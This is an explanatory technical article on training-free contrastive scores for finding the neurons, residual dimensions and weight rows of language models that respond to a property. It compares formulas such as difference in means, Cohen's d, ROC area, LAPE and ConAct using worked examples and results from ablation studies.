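# Training-free contrastive scores for finding the model components that carry a task's signal

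## What is a contrastive component score?

A contrastive component score is a number that measures how differently one small part of a trained neural network behaves on two sets of inputs, one with a property of interest and one without it. Researchers compute the score for every part of the network and treat the highest-scoring parts as the most involved with the property. The procedure involves no further training and does not change the network.

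For example, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied which parts of a language model respond to particular rules of English grammar. They used BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, and only one is grammatical, as with "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They ran the sentences through seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. Mistral-7B, one of the models, has 32 layers with 4,096 such numbers each, so every sentence yields 131,072 values at its final word. Each of these locations in the network then has two lists of values, one from the grammatical sentences and one from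 the ungrammatical sentences.

The simplest score is the difference between the averages of the two lists. A place that averages 2.0 on grammatical sentences and 0.5 on ungrammatical ones scores 1.5. Kryvosheieva and colleagues refined this by taking the absolute values of the activations before averaging and dividing the difference by an estimate of its uncertainty, which gives a t statistic. They kept the top 1% of places for each phenomenon, or 1,310 in Mistral-7B. They then set the activations at those places to zero and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

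The idea comes from brain imaging. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (*New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, 2010) scanned 37 people while presenting sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords ("BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER"), and marked the regions in each brain that responded more to the sentences. The location of language areas varies somewhat between people, so researchers use a short scan of this kind, called a localizer, to find them in each person before the main experiment. Ten years later, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (*Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, 2020) used a related method in language models to look for "expert units", neurons whose activation alone separates sentences that contain a concept from sentences that do not. Antverg and Belinkov (*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, 2021) ranked neurons simply by the difference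 in means. They named the method Probeless because competing methods all depended on a probe, a small classifier that must be trained. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (*The LLM Language Network*, 2025) then applied the brain localizer itself to 18 language models, using stimuli from the neuroscience experiments. The grammar study adapts their procedure to a narrower question.

### The parts of a transformer

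Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector of numbers for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most of them, a stack of blocks updates these vectors. A block has two parts. Its attention layer moves information between token positions, and its feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a block, leaving out normalization, as

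$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The residual stream is the vector $h$ that passes from block to block, and a residual dimension is one of its coordinates. Localizer studies call a residual dimension a unit. Mistral-7B has 131,072 of these units, counting 4,096 after each of its 32 blocks.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much every position should draw from the others, mixes their information in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP first expands the vector and then shrinks it again:

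$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}h' + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_{\text{out}}\,m + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of $m$, the definition that *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses. The weights in $W_{\text{in}}$ that produce this coordinate form a weight row. Setting the whole row to zero silences the neuron, apart from any constant contributed by the bias $b_{\text{in}}$.

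The word "neuron" has several meanings in the literature. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that it can mean a single dimension of any activation. Antverg and Belinkov use it for coordinates of a layer's output, while Suau and colleagues use it for the outputs of four linear layers in each block. "Component" is a safer general term that covers MLP neurons, residual dimensions, attention heads, weight rows and the dictionary features described below.

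A forward pass runs a model from input to output and computes every activation along the way. A backward pass starts from one number at the output, such as the probability of a certain word, and works back through the model to compute the gradient. For each activation, the gradient gives the rate at which that number would change if the activation changed slightly.

To find out what a component does, one can also overwrite it. Zero ablation replaces its activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over some body of text. Activation patching inserts the value that the component took on a different input. In all three cases the input stays fixed and the rest of the network computes as usual, so any change in the output traces back to the component. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, express the effect as

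$$\Delta F(o) = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o),$$

where $F$ is the output of interest, $o$ the component's activation and $\tilde{o}$ the substitute. This difference is the component's causal influence. A contrastive score never measures it, since computing the score means changing the input and leaving the component alone.

### The procedure

Most studies follow the same six steps, with a good deal of freedom in each.

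1. **Choose the contrast set.** The positive examples have the property and the negative ones lack it; ideally nothing else differs. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, so that length could not explain a difference. Suau and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences on each side for every concept. For some concepts the negative sentences contain the same word in another sense, such as "note" the reminder and "note" the musical pitch. A design can also have a third condition: the StereoSet sentences in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) have a blank that takes a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word or an unrelated one.

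2. **Record the activations.** One forward pass per example is enough. The researcher has to decide where to record. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the residual stream after each block, whereas the stereotype study took the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers before they join the stream, in order to see each layer's own contribution.

3. **Pool over tokens.** A twelve-token sentence gives twelve values per component, and the score needs one. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the value at the last token, which in a model that processes text from left to right is the only position computed from the whole sentence. Suau and colleagues took the maximum over the sentence. Antverg and Belinkov, who studied properties of single words, averaged over the pieces of each word.

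4. **Score.** A formula turns the two lists of pooled values into a separation score. It may be the difference in means, a t statistic or, for expert units, a measure of how well the activation works as a classifier.

5. **Keep the top *k*.** The cut-off is a matter of convention. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept 1% and repeated the main analyses with 0.5% and 5%. AlKhamissi and colleagues went down to 0.125% when they ablated units, and to about 0.03% when they tested how well the selected units predict activity in the human brain.

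6. **Test the selection.** The usual test is to ablate the selected components and compare the damage with what follows from ablating equally many components chosen at random.

The test needs examples that were not used to select the components. Fedorenko and colleagues warned that using the same data to define a brain region and to measure its response biases the results, and the warning applies at least as much to a network with a hundred thousand components. Every contrast, even a meaningless one, has a top 1% of components. Kryvosheieva and colleagues showed this by taking only grammatical sentences and randomly labeling half of them "ungrammatical". The procedure still returned a full set of units, but the sets from two halves of the data shared only 1.03% of their units on average, compared with 63% to 95% for the real phenomena.

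### Scores, gradients and trained selectors

Contrastive scores stand out among the ways of choosing components because they need only activations from forward passes and some arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues place them in a wider class called magnitude analysis, which they describe as "training-free but data-dependent". The class also includes scores without any contrast, such as the size of a weight row or how often a neuron is active on one kind of text.

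Gradient methods are also training-free, but they add a backward pass, which provides information about how the output depends on each component. Multiplying a component's activation by its gradient and reversing the sign estimates how the output would change if the activation were zero. The estimate is exact only when the output changes linearly with the activation. Edge attribution patching, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is a gradient method that also uses a contrast. It scores a connection between two components using one input that produces the behavior being studied and a slightly altered input that does not. The score is the change in the sending component's activation between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the output at the receiving component. If the output is insensitive to what the receiving component receives, the connection scores near zero even when the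 sending component's activation differs widely between the inputs, whereas a purely contrastive score does not account for that insensitivity.

The remaining methods require training. With a probe, researchers train a classifier to predict the property from the activations, then rank components by the size of the classifier's weights. With a mask, they use gradient descent to learn which components can be removed without changing the model's behavior, though Barez and colleagues caution that the result can depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate. Dictionary methods replace the components with learned features. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of dictionary, learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a set typically 16 to 128 times as large as the number of dimensions in the vector. Researchers hope that each feature stands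 for a single concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several.

Dictionary features are a borderline case of training-free scoring. The dictionary must be trained first, but its features can then be scored with forward passes alone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a score used to search for features involved in reasoning. It ranks features by how strongly and how often they are active around words like "Wait" and "Therefore".

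### What the ranking is for

Some researchers look for these components to explain how a model works. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the top units for different phenomena, found that several kinds of agreement (subject with verb, determiner with noun) share many of them, and concluded that agreement forms a real category inside the models. Others want to steer the model's output. When Suau and colleagues forced the top 50 of 414,720 candidate expert units for "football" to be active in GPT-2 Large, the model continued the abstract of their paper with text about coaches and shooting angles. Researchers also edit models, altering weights to make a permanent change such as removing a piece of knowledge, and prune them, deleting components to make them smaller.

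These uses require different things of the score. If the top units turned out to have no effect on the output, an explanation could still hold in a weaker form, as an account of where grammatical errors show up in the network rather than how the model processes them. Steering and editing would fail, because changing a component without influence achieves nothing. Pruning needs the bottom of the ranking to be right, because the model must be able to work without those components.

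Most uses therefore assume that a component which separates the examples also influences the output. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish encoded information, which an observer can recover from the activations, from used information, which changes what the model produces. A later layer may cancel a strongly active component, as Zhang and colleagues note. A component may also respond to ungrammatical sentences merely because they are unusual. Conversely, a component that is equally active on both sets scores zero, even though the model may need it to process either set. Localizers in neuroscience have the same problem. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* defines its language regions as the 10% of measured points, within each of six large areas, whose response to sentences most exceeds their response to nonwords, and it finds that these regions take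 part in a task that people can do without them.

Experiments can settle whether the assumption holds for a given model and task. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating any importance score by its correlation, across inputs, with the effect of intervening on the component. The obstacle is computation. Scoring all 131,072 residual dimensions of Mistral-7B on 500 sentence pairs takes 1,000 forward passes, while ablating each dimension separately on the same sentences would take about 131 million.

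## Which formulas are used, and when do their rankings differ?

The common formulas for a separation score can each rank a different component first. Three invented neurons, with four positive and four negative examples each, show this.

| Neuron | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 |
| C | 2.1, -1.9, 1.9, -2.1 | 0.2, -0.2, 0, 0 |

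Neuron A has high activations on only half of the positive examples, and also on one negative example. Neuron B's activations are small, but its values on positive examples never overlap with its values on negative ones. Neuron C's activation rises above zero on some positive examples and falls below zero on the rest, but stays close to zero on negative examples.

### Differences in means

The difference in means is

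$$\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations on the positive and the negative examples. It comes to 3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so A ranks first. This is the Probeless score of Antverg and Belinkov, except that they take its absolute value, so a neuron that is less active on the positive examples can also rank high. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, keep the sign, which sends such a neuron to the bottom. Two rankings under the name Probeless can therefore differ for this reason alone.

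The formula rewards a large shift in the average and ignores how much the activations vary around it. A's average of 5 on the positive examples describes none of them, since the neuron is always at 0 or at 10. Cohen's *d* corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread within the two lists:

$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)s_+^2 + (n_--1)s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}.$$

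Here $n$ is the number of examples in a list and $s$ is the list's standard deviation. A's spread is 4.97 and B's is 0.082, so *d* is 0.60 for A and 6.1 for B. B now ranks first, with a score about ten times A's, and C stays at 0.

Welch's *t* divides by the uncertainty of the difference instead of the spread of the activations:

$$t = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}.$$

If both lists have $n$ examples, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so the two formulas rank components identically. The rankings can differ when the lists differ in length, because *t* gives more weight to the spread of the shorter list and *d* to the spread of the longer one.

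The main practical difference is that *t* grows with the number of examples, so almost any component becomes statistically significant in the end. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, computed both scores for neurons in GPT-2 Medium, using 156 passages of Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and 153 passages of AI-written imitation. With samples of that size a *d* of about 0.22 is enough for p < 0.05, and 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons passed that threshold. A test that five neurons in six pass is no help in choosing among them, and Enkhbayar ranked by the absolute value of *d* instead and kept the top 500. (The effect sizes in this paper need some caution, since the text gives the largest as 1.4 and a table gives it as 3.12.)

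Both *d* and *t* divide by a measure of spread, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous score from a negligible difference in its activation. With few examples, the small spread may be due to chance.

### Scores that use only the order of the examples

One can also treat the activation as a classifier and measure how well it sorts the examples. The area under the ROC curve (the curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the decision threshold moves) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

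$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_i > b_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = b_j)\right].$$

The $a_i$ are the positive activations, the $b_j$ are the negative ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 16 pairs. Each of A's two 10s beats all four negative values, which gives 8 points. Each of its two 0s ties with three negative values and loses to the 8, which adds 3. The area is 11/16, or 0.69. B wins every pair and gets 1.0. C gets 0.5, the same as a component unrelated to the property, because its two high values win every pair and its two low values lose every pair.

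The score depends only on the order of the activations, so a single extreme activation cannot dominate it. But it also ignores the size of the gap between positive and negative activations. B would still get 1.0 if its negative activations were all 0.89. In a large model with an easy contrast, many components may tie at 1.0, and the score then can't be used to rank them against each other.

The area also falls below 0.5 for a component whose activation is lower on the positive examples. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on protein language models, handles this by using one minus the area for neurons with mostly negative activations. This would not change C's score, because one minus 0.5 is 0.5.

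Average precision depends most on the top of the list when examples are sorted from highest activation to lowest. It is calculated by finding, at each positive example, the share of examples up to and including it that are positive, and then averaging these shares. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, use this score to find their expert units, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies it to signed activations taken before the nonlinearity, at the last token. A gets 0.75 if its tied examples enter the list together, B gets 1.0, and C gets 0.73. C scores much higher here than on the ROC area because the top two examples in its list are both positive. A component that detects only some of the positive examples can therefore get a fairly high score, provided few negative examples rank among those it detects.

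Average precision has the drawback of depending on the share of positives. A component with constant activation scores exactly that share, which is 0.5 in the example. If every negative example appeared ten times, the constant component would drop to 0.09, A to 0.55 and C to 0.54, while all three ROC areas would stay the same. Adding negatives can also reverse the order of two components, because a false alarm near the top of the list then lowers the score more. Suau and colleagues deliberately use more negative than positive sentences, because negative sentences vary more. *Psychological Concept Neurons* counts the inputs for all other concepts as negative. An average precision of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of positives, and scores are not comparable between concepts with different shares.

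This sensitivity is sometimes an advantage. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a check for any measure of how well a neuron matches a concept: the score should fall when some of the concept's labels are removed or when labels are added to random inputs. For example, suppose ten of 1,000 inputs contain the concept, and an ideal neuron outputs 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest. If five of the ten lose their labels and count as negative, average precision falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The ROC area falls only to 0.997 and the difference in means to 0.995, because the mislabeled inputs are only five of the 995 negatives. In a balanced set of 500 positives and 500 negatives, losing half the labels would lower the ROC area to 0.83. For rare concepts, a high ROC area is therefore weak evidence that the component responds to this concept rather than a broader one.

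### Counting activations above a threshold

Some scores only register whether a component is active, meaning above some threshold $\delta$. Intersection over union, or IoU, compares the examples on which the component is active with the examples that have the property:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of examples that are active and positive}}{\text{number of examples that are active or positive}}.$$

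Fan and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of each neuron's own activations. With the median as the threshold, A is active on two positive examples and one negative example, so its IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. C also gets 0.4, and B gets 1.0. The scores depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of zero for every neuron, B is active on all eight examples and its IoU drops to 0.5.

The difference in firing frequency is the share of positive examples on which the component is active, minus the same share for negative examples. At a threshold of zero, it is 0.25 for A, 0.25 for C and 0 for B. B scores 0 because it is always active and only its strength changes, yet it separates the positive and negative examples best of the three by Cohen's *d*, ROC area and average precision.

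Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, use a ratio instead of a difference to find neurons that help detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They count a neuron as active above 1.0 and select it if it is active on training texts more than 1.5 times as often as on other texts. They explain that frequency alone is not enough because neurons for low-level features of words are active on nearly everything. However, the ratio favors rarely active neurons. A neuron active on 3% of training texts and 1% of other texts passes, but one active on 90% and 70% fails. With the paper's 100 texts of each kind, a neuron active on one training text and no other text also passes.

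The table shows the results. The last column replaces C's activations with their absolute values and is relevant to the choice between signed and absolute activations, discussed below.

| Score | A | B | C | C, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.60 | 6.1 | 0 | 16 |
| Welch's *t* | 0.85 | 8.7 | 0 | 23 |
| ROC area | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
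| Average precision | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| IoU, threshold at the median | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Firing-frequency difference, threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Rankings also differ in real models, though less neatly. Fan and colleagues compared the top neurons that six methods chose for parts of speech in the language model BERT. Four of the six were trained probes. They measured the overlap of two selections as the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either. The average overlap with the other methods was 0.27 for Probeless and 0.16 for IoU, compared with 0.02 for a random selection. Two sets of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.27 share about 21 neurons. The methods clearly pick up something in common, but changing the formula could lead researchers to identify quite different individual neurons.

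### Signed or absolute activations

Neuron C looks useless by most of the formulas because its high and low values cancel. Taking absolute values first turns its positive examples into 2.1, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, which average 2.0, and its negative examples then average 0.1. The difference becomes 1.9 and *d* is about 16, well above B's. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take absolute values in this way before they compute their *t* statistic. Taking the absolute value of the finished score, as Probeless does, would not help because the score is already zero.

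A component like C might be positive for singular subjects, negative for plural ones, and near zero in word lists that have no subject. A localizer that compares sentences with word lists should probably find it, but only absolute values will. However, absolute values miss a component that is +1 on every positive example and -1 on every negative example, because its absolute difference is 0 while its signed difference is 2. Neither version is safe to use alone, and computing both takes no further forward passes.

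The choice matters only if the model uses negative values. In older networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, an MLP neuron's output is never negative. Most current language models use smoother functions such as SiLU, defined as $x$ times the logistic function of $x$. SiLU turns an input of -2 into -0.24, and its output never falls below about -0.28. Researchers have often treated neurons with these small negative outputs as if they were off.

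Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer whose pre-activations (the values before the nonlinearity) depart most from a normal distribution. They then set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. This sharply reduced accuracy on BLiMP and on a second grammar benchmark, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

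As a stricter control, Kong and colleagues applied the same intervention to the neurons with the most ordinary distributions, adding neurons until the model predicted text as badly as it did after the original intervention. This took between 20% and 50% of the neurons in each layer, yet grammar stayed largely intact. On eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the control raised Llama's error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the original intervention. The words that were harder to predict after the original intervention than after this control were mostly determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation.

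The experiment by Kong and colleagues shows that differences between negative values can matter. If a neuron has a pre-activation of -0.5 on one kind of word and -2 on another, signed and absolute averages both preserve the difference, but a count of positive activations is zero in both cases. The result is stronger evidence against firing frequencies with a threshold at zero than for absolute values. It does not show that absolute activations give a better ranking, because Kong and colleagues selected the neurons by the shape of their distribution and not with a contrast set.

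*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same limitation using an explicit contrast between languages. It selects neurons whose activations in one language overlap little with those in six others. Between 63% and 72% of the neurons it selects for English have a negative average activation on English text, so a score that counts only positive activations can hardly identify them as English neurons.

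### When is a large activation informative?

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten makes the difference in means ten times as large but doesn't change *d*, *t*, ROC area or average precision. Raw differences therefore favor components with large activations, and that size can be arbitrary. In an MLP with ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten makes its raw score ten times as high without changing what the model computes or how important the neuron is.

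The output weights also show when size does mean something. MLP neuron $i$ adds $m_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $m_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Between the negative and the positive examples, its average contribution changes by a vector of length

$$|\Delta_i|\,\lVert w_i \rVert.$$

The rescaling trick does not change this product, which is the distance by which the neuron moves the residual stream. If the columns have similar lengths, ranking by raw differences gives nearly the same order as ranking by this distance. In that case, standardized scores discard useful information about the size of the difference. If all of B's activations were divided by 100, its *d* would still be 6.1 and its ROC area still 1.0, but the neuron would add almost nothing to the stream. A sensible compromise would be to require a minimum *d* or ROC area and rank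 the remaining neurons by $|\Delta_i|\,\lVert w_i \rVert$, although this still does not measure causal influence.

Activation size also affects the ablation tests that researchers use to validate a score. Setting an activation of 10 to zero is a much bigger change than setting one of 0.1 to zero. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the neurons that respond to a grammatical construction. One method excludes neurons whose activations are large only because of their token's position in the text. At every training stage examined, ablating the neurons chosen by this method did less damage than ablating those chosen by the others. The paper attributes this to larger activations causing more damage when ablated. A score biased toward large activations can therefore do well in an ablation test partly because of that bias.

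*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tests whether the damage from its intervention comes from how far the neurons move. The intervention replaces a neuron's activation with its average in the other languages, which moves the selected neurons far by construction. The control moved randomly chosen neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the loss (the model's average prediction error per token) by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The distance in standard deviations therefore does not explain the damage. The paper also reports that four measures that ignore scale selected nearly identical neurons, while two distances that depend on scale selected different ones.

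### More than two classes

With several languages, emotions or parts of speech, a score can measure either whether a component responds to the attribute at all or whether it singles out one class. Probeless in its general form does the former. Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute differences between the class means $q(z)$ over all pairs of classes:

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|.$$

With three classes, the sum of absolute differences between each pair of class means depends only on the highest and lowest means, so means of 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0.5, 0 get the same score. With four classes, means of 1, 1, 0, 0 score 4, while means of 1, 0, 0, 0 score 3, so components that split the classes evenly outrank components that single out one class.

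The usual scores for finding specialists start from the firing frequency $P_c$, the share of tokens in class $c$ on which the neuron's activation is positive. Activation-probability entropy, or LAPE, comes from work by Tianyi Tang and colleagues in 2024 on neurons specific to one language. It rescales a neuron's frequencies so that they sum to 1 and computes their entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c, \qquad \tilde P_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}.$$

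Low entropy means that the firing is concentrated in a few classes. The rescaling discards how often the neuron fires overall, so LAPE can favor a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose neuron D fires on 99% of the tokens in one class and on 50% in each of two others, while neuron E fires on 10%, 1% and 1%. D's entropy is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, and E's is 0.57. LAPE therefore ranks E far above D, although D's firing rate differs by 49 percentage points between classes and E's by only 9. For this reason, users of LAPE usually add a filter that removes rarely active neurons.

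Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the contrastive activation margin, or ConAct. It assigns each neuron to the class with the highest frequency and scores it by the lead over the runner-up:

$$\mathrm{ConAct} = P_{(1)} - P_{(2)}.$$

D scores 0.49 and E scores 0.09. They wanted to improve on MAD, the absolute difference between a neuron's frequency in one class and its average frequency over all classes. MAD stands for "mean activation difference", though in this work it is a difference in frequencies. In two of their three models, roughly a tenth of all neurons had frequencies that varied between cultures by more than their own mean. Such a neuron can be far from its average for many cultures without being specific to any of them.

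The tradeoff is that ConAct misses neurons that two classes share. If a neuron fires with frequencies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 across four classes, its ConAct margin is zero, while MAD gives 0.4 for every class. MAD also detects neurons that fire less in one class than in the others.

Neurons shared between languages can matter more than neurons specific to one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* groups languages by how much their activations overlap and finds that 93% of the neurons it associates with Chinese belong to groups of languages, most often the Chinese-Japanese group. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in that group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese Wikipedia text and 0.92 on Japanese. Replacing the activations of the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 0.01.

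### Comparisons under intervention

If the scores rank components differently, one can ablate the top components in each ranking and compare the effects. Ablating a good selection should reduce accuracy on the class it belongs to and have little effect on the other classes. Zhao and colleagues ran this test in the culture study with questions about pictures from 25 cultures, removing the top 1% of neurons for each culture. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) repeated the comparison with emotions in recorded speech and the top 0.5%. In each table cell, the first number is the change in accuracy on the neurons' own class, in percentage points, and the second is the average change on the other classes.

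| Model | Frequency alone | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (cultures) | +1.0 / +1.1 | +0.6 / +0.6 | -4.6 / -1.3 | -5.5 / -0.6 |
| Pangea-7B (cultures) | +1.0 / +0.9 | -0.7 / -0.4 | -4.2 / -1.3 | -4.3 / -0.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (cultures) | -2.5 / -2.7 | -4.4 / -4.4 | -1.5 / -0.5 | -1.4 / -0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (emotions) | -7.6 / -7.3 | +1.0 / 0.0 | -13.1 / +0.2 | -13.5 / +1.8 |
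| Kimi-Audio (emotions) | +0.3 / -0.6 | -0.8 / -0.9 | -13.6 / -1.3 | -11.7 / +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (emotions) | -34.6 / -35.3 | -6.5 / -1.9 | -15.2 / -2.0 | -14.6 / +0.7 |

Ranking by frequency alone finds frequently active neurons that every class depends on. This is clearest in Audio Flamingo 3, where accuracy fell by 35 points across all classes. LAPE mostly fails to isolate a class. MAD and ConAct both succeed, with similar results. ConAct has the wider gap between the target class and the others in four models, and MAD has the wider gap in LLaVA and Kimi-Audio.

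Amplifying neurons gives less consistent results than removing them. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat a sentence with a given emotion while doubling the activations of the selected neurons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, amplifying ConAct neurons raised the share of outputs with the right emotion by 4.3 points, and amplifying MAD neurons raised it by 2.6, as measured by an automatic classifier. Amplifying the ConAct neurons also raised the word error rate from 19% to 30%. In Kimi-Audio, the gain from ConAct was 1.2 points with one automatic judge and 7.7 with another. In MiniCPM-o, amplifying the neurons selected for an emotion never changed the result for that emotion by more than about 0.4 points, whichever formula selected them.

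Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) have since made ConAct their default in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, citing its stronger effects under intervention. The evidence supports choosing ConAct or MAD over LAPE for this kind of task, but little more. The studies share a first author with the paper that introduced ConAct. They also compare only scores computed from firing frequencies, so they don't show how Cohen's *d* or the ROC area would have done.

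*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tests whether the restriction to frequencies is itself a handicap. For each neuron and each pair of languages $k$ and $k'$ it computes the overlap of the two activation distributions,

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right)dv,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. It selects the neurons with the least overlap between one language, or a small group of languages, and the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B the single-language neurons did 4.9 times as much damage to their own language as LAPE's selection, per neuron, on Wikipedia text. The 1,983 neurons that only the overlap method selected raised the loss on their own language by 0.295 on average, against 0.103 for the 3,598 that only LAPE selected.

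The English results show why. Intervening on LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect on English text, while intervening on those from the overlap method raised the loss by 1.47. The paper also used the neurons to switch the language of generated text. For switching into English, the success rate was 96% with neurons whose average on English was positive and 71% with those whose average was negative. For switching out of English, it was 15% with the positive neurons and 75% with the negative ones. With LAPE's neurons, it was 97% into English and 1% out of it.

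How badly a frequency score does also depends on where one records the activation. Llama and many other current models have a gated MLP, which computes

$$m = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h') \odot (W_{\text{up}}h'),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. LAPE and the studies by Zhao and colleagues use the first factor, the gate, which is positive on about 25% of tokens, with clear differences between languages. The value that actually reaches the output weights is the product $m$. It is positive about half the time in every language, because the second factor can have either sign, so firing frequencies at that point carry almost no information about language. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* scored the product instead of the gate, and still intervened on the gate, LAPE and a later variant of it lost 74% to 90% of their selectivity, the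 ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others. The overlap method lost 29% to 37%.

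## Which parts of a network can be scored, from single neurons to weight rows?

A separation score needs one number per example, and almost any part of a network can supply one. MLP neurons are the simplest case because each has a single activation value. Residual dimensions also have a single value each, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Attention heads produce vectors, and weights have no activation of their own, so scoring either requires an extra step to get a single number.

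### MLP neurons and their weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in a gated MLP as three weight vectors. For neuron $i$, these are row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$, which read from the residual stream, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, which writes to it. In Mistral-7B each vector has 4,096 weights, so ranking neurons also ranks groups of 12,288 weights, which is how researchers get from an activation score to a list of weights to edit. Zeroing any one of the three vectors silences the neuron, because SiLU(0) is 0 and a product with a zero factor is 0.

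The product $|\Delta_i|\,\lVert w_i \rVert$, introduced above as the distance by which a neuron moves the residual stream, ignores the direction of the movement. If two neurons change the stream by +3 and -3 along the same direction, each gets a score of 3, although together they change nothing. The difference in the MLP's average output is exactly the sum of the neurons' differences,

$$D = \sum_i \Delta_i w_i,$$

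so one can also compute each neuron's share of it:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\Delta_i\,(w_i \cdot D)}{\lVert D \rVert^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and a neuron with a negative share works against the overall difference. Computing the shares takes no further forward passes.

In a gated MLP, the sign of $\Delta_i$ means little by itself, because reversing the signs of a neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and its column in $W_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of the neuron's activation without changing the model's outputs. A neuron that is "less active" on positive examples could therefore be "more active" in an equivalent model, although the change it writes, $\Delta_i w_i$, is the same in both.

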